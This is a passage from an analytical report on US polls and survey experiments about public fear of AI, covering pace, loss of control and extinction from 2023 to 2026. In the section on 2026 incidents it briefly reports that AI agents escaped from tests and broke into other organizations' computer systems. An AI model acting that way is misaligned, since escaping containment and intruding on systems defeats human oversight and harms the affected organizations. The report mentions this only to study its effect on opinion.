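Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of four things American AI companies should do. The poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's Arabic-language news report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

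The three in ten who chose a stop in the Quinnipiac poll and the "very few" in the CBS survey were responding to different options. Quinnipiac offered a temporary, conditional stop for powerful systems only, whereas CBS described a complete halt. Most people who choose a conditional stop may simply want AI properly tested before it goes further. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, more than the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop.

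Poll results on a pause vary just as widely. In Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, 48% favored pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favored continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In another September poll that Common Dreams covered, more than two thirds of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development until guardrails are in place. A year earlier, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, found just under two thirds in favor of a pause until safety is proven.

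Support was higher when the question gave a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it. Politico also asked respondents to choose between the pause and a real alternative, and about a fifth didn't know which they preferred. The 69% who backed a six-month pause in the 2023 AIMS supplement were likewise responding to a limited proposal. Because the questions differed, the gap between that 69% and Politico's 48% isn't evidence that a pause has lost support.

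Pollsters get the largest majorities when they set speed against something everyone wants:

| Poll | Slower or more careful | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024: a careful, controlled approach, or being first to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and of Republicans | not given |
| Axios Harris, May 2025: getting AI right even if slower, or advancing quickly despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
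| Fox News, December 2025: careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026: developing AI safely and responsibly, or staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |

The first two rows come from TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), the third from Fox News, and the last from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Their agreement is impressive, but few people would oppose getting things right or acting responsibly. The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows how much this wording raises agreement, because the same 1,277 people also said whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad. 55% said good, 13% said bad, and nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer. Many people who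 put safety first were therefore unwilling to say outright that AI should slow down.

Even the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option. He thought they wanted a "third way" between a halt and free rein for companies. The institute promotes a policy, and its poll questions could lead people toward it, but the CBS and Quinnipiac results two years later fit his description well.

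### The belief that AI could escape control

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked about the gravest danger several times since 2023. The statements below use the wording in news reports, which may not match the questionnaires exactly.

| Date | Respondents | Statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | adults | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| August 2025 | adults | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
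| October 2026 | registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared on 17 May, the day after Altman's Senate testimony and almost two weeks before the extinction statement. A majority therefore believed that AI could threaten civilization before the heads of the leading companies signed that statement. The pause letter and Hinton's warning had already appeared and may have contributed to this belief. None of these polls predates ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the belief jumped in 2023 as general worry did.

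In August 2025, 58% of all adults held this belief, according to Government Technology. The 2026 figure, from 14 months later, is 62%, but it covers only registered voters. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that roughly the same share of voters had held this view in August 2025. If about 62% of voters agreed then, the apparent 4-point rise comes from leaving out people who aren't registered to vote. Assuming the same gap between voters and all adults in 2026, about 58% of adults would still have agreed.

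The three-point fall between 2023 and 2025 is also small. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a margin of error of 1.5 points for its August 2025 survey of 4,446 adults from a random-sample panel. The fall could be real, but a change of wording could easily produce it, and there is no sign that belief in this danger grew.

Over the same period, the time horizon of the best AI models grew from about four minutes to as much as 27 hours. If each gain in ability persuaded more people that AI could get out of control, the share who agreed should have risen a great deal. It had room to rise, because in August 2025 only 58% of adults agreed, while 20% disagreed and 22% were unsure or didn't answer.

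A flat line can have other explanations, however. As with Pew's question, people who already agreed in 2023 may have become much more worried without changing their answer. Opposite shifts in opinion may also have canceled out, as they did between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's data.

Other answers changed over these years, so the public wasn't ignoring AI. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults for Reuters in June 2026, and 73% were concerned about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (Konduparty, 2026). Quinnipiac recorded much larger changes between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

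So people became more pessimistic about their work and daily lives, while the belief that AI could endanger humanity changed little. This may be partly because people can see AI at work, or at least read about layoffs, and revise their opinion, but they have no comparable evidence about human extinction. Most people can learn little from a faster chatbot about whether anyone will be able to switch off its successors, so their answers may depend more on their general outlook, or on films, than on the latest model.

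The pattern resembles the plateau in general worry. The sudden appearance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have raised the share of people who hold this belief to about 60% by May 2023, with later progress adding little.

The public also distinguishes between losing control of AI and the end of humanity, and many people apparently expect the first but not the second. In the August 2025 poll, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, while 58% thought it could risk the future of humankind. More people agreed with the first statement even though its wording was stronger ("will" rather than "could"). One possible reason is that uncontrollable consequences can include mass unemployment or a flood of fake videos.

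### Is it 73%, 63% or 33%?

Within about five weeks in September and October 2026, news stories reported that 73%, 63% and 33% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity. The figures come from polls by Quinnipiac, Politico and ABC News with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. Opinion didn't lurch about that much. Each pollster asked for something different:

| Poll | What people were answering | Result |
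|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, late September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | How great is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The first row measures concern about a possibility that the question deliberately words as remote, using "future", "could" and "potentially". People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance would have good reason to say "somewhat concerned", so the 73% is the share who take the possibility seriously rather than the share who expect it.

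The other two questions are about probability, but they draw the line in different places. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives a breakdown of Politico's result, from 2,064 adults whom the London firm Public First surveyed online. Some 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Counting only the top two answers gives:

17 + 20 = 37%

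That 37% is close to the 33% who told ABC that there was a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Without the milder answers, the three polls' results are 38%, 37% and 33%, instead of up to 40 points apart.

The similar results suggest that roughly a third of Americans have this fear strongly in late 2026, and another quarter to a third have it weakly. The comparison is loose because "very concerned", "significant risk" and "high risk" mean different things. Headline writers can report either the first group alone or both groups combined.

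Fewer people agree when a question asks them to commit to a stronger claim. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 22% accepted Yudkowsky's claim in the YouGov poll from the same week. Both polls came before the most dramatic news of the summer and autumn, so a little of the difference could be a real increase. But YouGov's statement offered no middle answer between certain death and disagreement, which is enough to explain why fewer people accepted it.

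Looser wording has a similar effect in older polls. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey, about three in four of both Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, almost the same as Quinnipiac's 73% three years later. The samples and questions differ too much for a proper comparison, but this is another hint that the share of people who find the idea believable hasn't grown much since 2023.

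People's estimates of the danger don't fully predict what they want done about it. Politico found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that China would ignore it. Only 37% saw a significant or near-certain risk, so at least 11% wanted a pause although they rated the risk as moderate or lower. They may have been thinking about jobs, or may consider a moderate chance of extinction enough to justify a pause.

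### Did the incidents of 2026 change people's minds?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' computer systems. If the public had been missing evidence about runaway systems, these disclosures should have had an effect.

The polls show little sign so far of a change over the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September, a difference well within the margin of error. The large rise, from 44%, came before March. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is even more relevant, and voters answered it about the same way in October 2026 as in August 2025. The figures on pace also look similar, at 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, but the comparison is weak because the answer options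 differed.

Reuters/Ipsos did find a small increase on another question. The share who said that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% by 20 September, the highest since the question began in March. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming the August poll was the same size, the margin of error for the change is:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,277 + 0.25 / 1,277) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

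A three-point rise is small enough that it could be due to chance. August is also a poor baseline because OpenAI had disclosed an incident over the summer, and some people had presumably heard about it.

Some evidence suggests that worry is rising. YouGov titled its report on an Economist poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Worry may have risen on only some questions, or risen for a few days and then fallen back. The September polls took place in an unusual month. An Anthropic researcher had quit over the danger of extinction, another had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight.

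Even a clear rise in September would therefore have been hard to attribute to the agents. People could have been reacting to the break-ins, to the frightened researchers or to executives asking for limits on their own industry. The same problem arose in the spring of 2023, when new models and famous warnings came out at the same time.

The share of voters who think AI could get out of control did not rise much, despite dramatic evidence that AI agents can slip out of their developers' control and some of the most alarming warnings since 2023. Perhaps most people whom such events would convince already believed this. The incidents may also have seemed remote, since they mainly affected companies' computers. The measurements are only weeks old, so they can't rule out a slower effect.

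### Where the fear ranks

A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still worry more about something else. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll asked the same people how great they thought several risks were:

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
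| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction comes last, behind risks such as hacking, which makes sense if people are judging how likely each outcome is and not how bad it would be. More surprisingly, almost twice as many people saw a high risk that humans will become unable to make decisions without AI (third row) as saw a high risk of extinction. People would lose control by gradually handing over their decisions and forgetting how to make them, without any rebellion by machines. Pollsters rarely ask about this fear, but it seems to be much more common than the fear of extinction that makes headlines.

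The order is similar in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, where the questions were more loosely worded and every number was higher. Political chaos caused by America's rivals came first at 77%, followed by permanent job losses (71%), uncontrollable consequences (67%), AI replacing in-person relationships (66%), its use of electricity (61%) and the future of humankind (58%). Wording can change the share of people who fear extinction by 25 points or more, but extinction came last on both lists.

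In the more recent October 2026 poll, voters were also more likely to see AI as a threat to American workers (84%) than to think it could get out of control and risk humankind's future (62%). Fewer voters saw foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to workers.

People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. A third is still a large minority for a danger that was mostly hypothetical a few years ago. But the majority's fear is closer to the old worry about dangerous weapons in the wrong hands, and making AI more obedient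 would not relieve it.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. People can also support keeping AI under human control while thinking the danger is small, or while worrying mainly about which humans are in charge.

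Voters who have to choose among political issues give AI a much lower priority. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name it. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both:

27 − 25 = 2

2 / 27 ≈ 7%

Only about 7% of people who expect AI to wipe out humanity put AI among their top two issues, compared with 6% of voters in general. Rounding makes the exact figure uncertain, but expecting this catastrophe hardly seems to raise AI's political priority.

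The headline's "don't care" is a slight overstatement. A voter can care about a danger but leave it off a list of two concerns, particularly if rent is due this month and extinction might be decades away. Some people may also see no point in voting on something they can't influence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, named job losses as his top concern, recalled the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

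But the low priority does suggest that many people who say extinction is likely don't treat that belief as one to act on. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that public opinion can then change quickly. That poll ended in early June, before the summer's disclosures. By October Reuters was describing AI as a significant issue in the midterm campaign, so more voters may now consider it a high priority, even though the share who think it could get out of control has hardly changed.

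## Whether speed causes the fear: what experiments show

Polls can show that fear and fast progress coincided, but testing whether one causes the other requires an experiment. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. The groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the texts.

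If people fear losing control of AI because it is improving quickly, they would be less afraid if the same abilities had arrived over several decades. Other explanations for the fear fit the polls about equally well. People may be worried mainly about their jobs, or they may distrust the companies that build AI and the governments that are supposed to supervise them. They may fear what criminals and dictators will do with AI, or they may have believed the famous scientists who told them in 2023 that it was dangerous.

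Several of these can be true at once. Someone who distrusts OpenAI has an extra reason to object when it moves fast, and a worker who could retrain over 20 years may panic at having only two. An experiment can help by changing one factor while holding the others constant.

### Why speed might frighten people

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides on many qualities. Two dimensions, each made up of qualities that tended to go together, explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which is high when people feel unable to control a hazard and think it could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

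Fast progress should keep AI unfamiliar, because a new model appears before people have got used to the last one. It could also add to dread if people conclude that nobody is controlling it. But people also become more familiar with AI as they use it, and often find it useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's approach to AI, points to a consistent tendency across technologies for people to regard the ones they find useful as safer. Under Slovic's theory, fast progress could therefore calm people as well as frighten them.

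According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in abstract terms and about near ones in concrete detail. If AI is improving quickly, its dangers are closer in time, so they should feel more real. But in this theory an event can also be distant because it is far away in space, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. A forecast that AI will transform the world within two years brings the event closer in time but may also make it seem less likely. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (2025) notes that studies applying the theory to climate change have had mixed results, and argues that most of them didn't test the different kinds of distance separately.

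People also tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite experiments on it going back to 1975, and note that it affects even highly educated people who know about it. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two might expect it to keep gaining an hour every 3.6 months:

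| Time from now | Expected with steady growth | Actual with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4.3 hours | about 10 hours |
| 2 years | 7.7 hours | about 100 hours |

This bias could weaken the claim that speed causes the fear, since people can't be frightened by a speed they don't perceive. Trippenbach and colleagues think the bias makes forecasts of runaway progress feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. But people who keep underestimating AI will keep being surprised by it, and repeated surprises might be frightening.

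### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing speed itself. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on several policies.

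Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). If speed frightens people, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the 2060 group the least. Shorter timelines also generally didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read about AI were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that didn't, but they wanted much the same policies.

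UC Merced's press article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes people with shorter timelines as slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. This conflicts with the abstract and with a later passage in the article, which reports that people who expected imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those with distant timelines. The article also reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

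That fits the idea that a forecast can come closer in time while seeming less likely. The 2060 group differed significantly from the group with no timeline, but that doesn't show that it also differed from the 2026 group. Menon and Zhang didn't test whether people found the forecasts believable, so their explanation is a reasonable guess.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question is roughly:

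1.96 × √(0.25 / 610 + 0.25 / 610) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

A timeline could have raised worry by three or four points without Menon and Zhang detecting it, but they would probably have detected an effect as large as the 14-point rise that Pew recorded in 2023.

The main limitation for understanding the fear of losing control is that both the texts and the questions were about work. The earlier date had no clear effect, even though losing a job in 2026 rather than 2060 is plainly worse for someone aged 30. People might react differently to a short deadline for learning to control AI, where the time available to prepare matters more. Menon and Zhang's result makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

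### What warnings do

There is better evidence that warnings can change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. Some people read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

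These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |

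\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The first row gives the clearest evidence that warnings themselves can raise the fear of catastrophe. The effect is modest, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question, the rise in the third study wasn't significant after correction.

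The other rows address the complaint by the DAIR critics and others that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, the headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and the third study didn't reproduce it. If anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to believe that AI could also cause present harms. Every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

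When asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, however, people rated existential harms about the same as present harms and benefits. Taken literally, this would mean that a threat to human survival is no more significant than biased software. Some people may have found extinction too implausible to imagine when rating its impact, or may have used the top of the scale for anything bad. Either way, ratings of existential risk on such a scale are a rough measure of fear.

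In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked participants, among other things, whether they agreed that people might no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. One group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. One passage described AI progress as rapid and unpredictable, and included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

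After reading, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that the results on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if the reading had changed people's views as if it hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was about 147,000 for the effect on society.

The result on loss of control was inconclusive, so the articles may or may not have had an effect. The group was small, and Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading to avoid repetition, so a shift in the answers could also have come from the change in wording. Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that speed was the cause, because the articles also gave many other reasons for alarm.

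Their main experiment, with the other 718 people, tested the effect of describing AI in human terms in an article, for example as something that thinks and makes decisions. The wording made little or no difference to 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. This is relevant to the 2023 pause letter, which critics faulted for its talk of "digital minds". At least over a single reading, what an article says about AI seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human.

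### Is speed a persuasive argument?

An informal study by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, compared speed with other reasons for concern. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", both before and after reading one of eleven arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

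The argument about speed was among the three that raised estimates most, along with arguments about people using AI for bad ends and about AI as a catastrophic tool. AI Impacts groups all three as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand, and they raised estimates more than arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents. Speed may therefore worry people more because society could lose control of events than because a machine might rebel.

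But the effects were tiny. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Across the ten real arguments, estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. People also rated the dummy argument about music third most compelling, which suggests that many were rating something other than its bearing on human survival.

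The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it mentioned that experts put the risk at around 5%. Many participants had started with a higher estimate and may have found that reassuring. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against the theory that expert warnings caused the fear. In 2023 most people encountered expert opinion through Hinton's alarm or the extinction statement, neither of which gave such a low figure.

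A longer and more personal warning can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

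The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

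| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had no control group, the speaker helped write up the results, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% thought before the talk that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Still, if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, as the results by familiarity suggest, the warnings of spring 2023 came when the public was most receptive, and similar warnings in 2026 would have had less effect because most people had heard them before. That would help explain why the Reuters/Ipsos figure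 on AI and humanity's future has hardly moved.

Asking people whether they feel more worried, without measuring their worry beforehand, gives much larger effects. In a small pilot by Wilson, 79% said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks had made them more concerned. In the AI Impacts study, 20% raised their estimates. The two studies used different materials, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

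### Using AI and watching it work

The experiments with texts did not test the most obvious way people learned about AI in 2023, which was by trying it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested this for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) in late July 2023, when general worry in the United States was near its new peak. They gave 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

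In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT were no more worried about losing their jobs than people who didn't. They were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. ChatGPT users did become more supportive of left-leaning social policies, perhaps because they expected to benefit from AI while other people lost out.

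This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people became frightened in 2023 simply because they discovered how capable chatbots were. The result fits Slovic's approach, since practical use makes a technology more familiar and more obviously useful. But everyone in the experiment already had an account, so the result may not apply to people who had avoided ChatGPT. The participants also used it for an email and some reading, which is very different from watching an agent do a week's work.

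People may react differently when they see AI do their own job. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Watching such a video is closer to seeing progress than reading a sentence with a date in it, but the video still shows only what AI can do at one moment, not how quickly it got there.

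### Jobs, misuse and distrust

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues tested how 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy responded to political arguments about AI and automation. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

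The pessimistic statement, about worse working conditions and fewer jobs, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues had around 3,000 people in each group, so they could detect effects less than half as large as Menon and Zhang could. The statements Battiston and colleagues used also included promises of specific action, which probably made intervention easier to imagine than a forecast alone did.

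So a message about jobs can shift opinion without mentioning machines escaping human control. Getting people to act is much harder. Nearly 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had mostly avoided the subject.

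Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would move people to act. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst of the six themes overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

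The test measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show that people are unafraid of extinction. A message can frighten people and still leave them with no idea what to do. Because people had to choose between messages, the scores are only relative, so a theme can come last even if everyone finds it fairly convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to exponential growth bias and people's reluctance to think about death, but they didn't test either explanation.

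Even so, the result weakens the case that fear of extinction causes most worry about AI. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues also report, found that 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People can have these worries even about AI that does exactly what its makers intended.

Some evidence also supports fear of misuse as an explanation. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that when Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology studies, asked people about 16 possible concerns, they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control as substantially more worrying than the others. All three involve people using AI against other people. The arguments that raised estimates most in the AI Impacts study were also about human behavior. But a ranking of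 worries can't show what caused them, and faster progress could make scams and propaganda worse.

Distrust is the least tested of the rival explanations. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Distrust might make people object to the pace of AI, or a reckless pace might make them distrust the developers. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by attributing the same technical advance to either a trusted or a distrusted organization, but none of the studies described here did so.

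### One short text and a year of progress

These experiments support the warnings explanation more directly than the speed explanation. Warnings raised belief in catastrophic risk in repeated trials, whereas an earlier arrival date had no clear effect even on worry about jobs. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the speed explanation, which nobody has tested as well. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on warnings used larger samples than Menon and Zhang's work on arrival dates, and measured beliefs about the specific danger the headlines described.

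Reading a short text is also very different from living through 2023, when someone who followed the news saw dozens of stories about AI, tried or heard about several new products, and discussed them with friends. Baumann and colleagues found that over a similar period the Swiss public became noticeably less willing to let AI make decisions. Small effects might add up over months of exposure or fade within days. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only immediate reactions, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that theirs can't follow changes in a person's views over time. Haslberger and colleagues cite research suggesting that information experiments often fail to change behavior even where real exposure to technology does.

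By 2024, nearly everyone in a control group had already heard that AI was improving quickly and that some experts were frightened, so an experiment run then can measure only the effect of one more message. A text about fast progress might have had a large effect in October 2022 and almost none two years later. In that case, we could learn little from the null result about what caused the original jump.

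No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the speed of AI progress and measured the fear of losing control. Menon and Zhang varied the arrival date but asked about work. Hou and colleagues asked about control, but their alarming articles combined speed with other content. AI Impacts tested an argument about speed but did not include a version with slow progress.

A better experiment would describe the same AI system to everyone and change only how long it had taken to develop. Half the respondents might learn that its abilities had built up over ten years, and the other half that most had appeared in the past year. Researchers could then ask respondents whether people would be able to correct the system or switch it off, and ask them again a month later. They would also need to ask whether respondents believed the account of its development, since the 2026 forecast may have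 failed because people did not believe it.

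## Who worries: age, sex, education, politics and country

No experiment has isolated the effect of speed, but the groups within a poll offer another clue. All Americans lived through the same progress in AI. If progress alone determined how worried people were, young and old, and Republicans and Democrats, should have changed their minds at about the same time. In 2023 they did. Pew Research Center gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a second analysis by Pew Research Center gives the share of each party, counting independents who lean toward it:

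| Group | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 | Change 2022–23 | Change 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% | +13 | +13 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +14 | +3 |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% | +16 | −12 |
| Ages 65 and older | 45% | 61% | 59% | +16 | −2 |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 49% | +14 | −10 |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 56% | +15 | +10 |

Worry rose by 13 to 16 points in every group between 2022 and 2023. Because the rise was about equal across both parties and all ages, a single politician or television channel probably didn't cause it. Better chatbots and the famous warnings both remain plausible causes.

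After 2023, worry rose among people under 30 and fell among people aged 50 to 64. The national figure stayed flat because the changes across age groups roughly canceled out. AI improved just as fast for both of these groups, so its speed can't by itself explain the difference.

### Have the young overtaken the old?

In 2023, 61% of Americans aged 65 or older were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. By June 2026 the gap had shrunk from 19 points to 4, and Pew describes the two groups as on par. Nearly all of the change came from rising concern among people under 30. The share of that group who were mainly excited fell from 17% to 11%.

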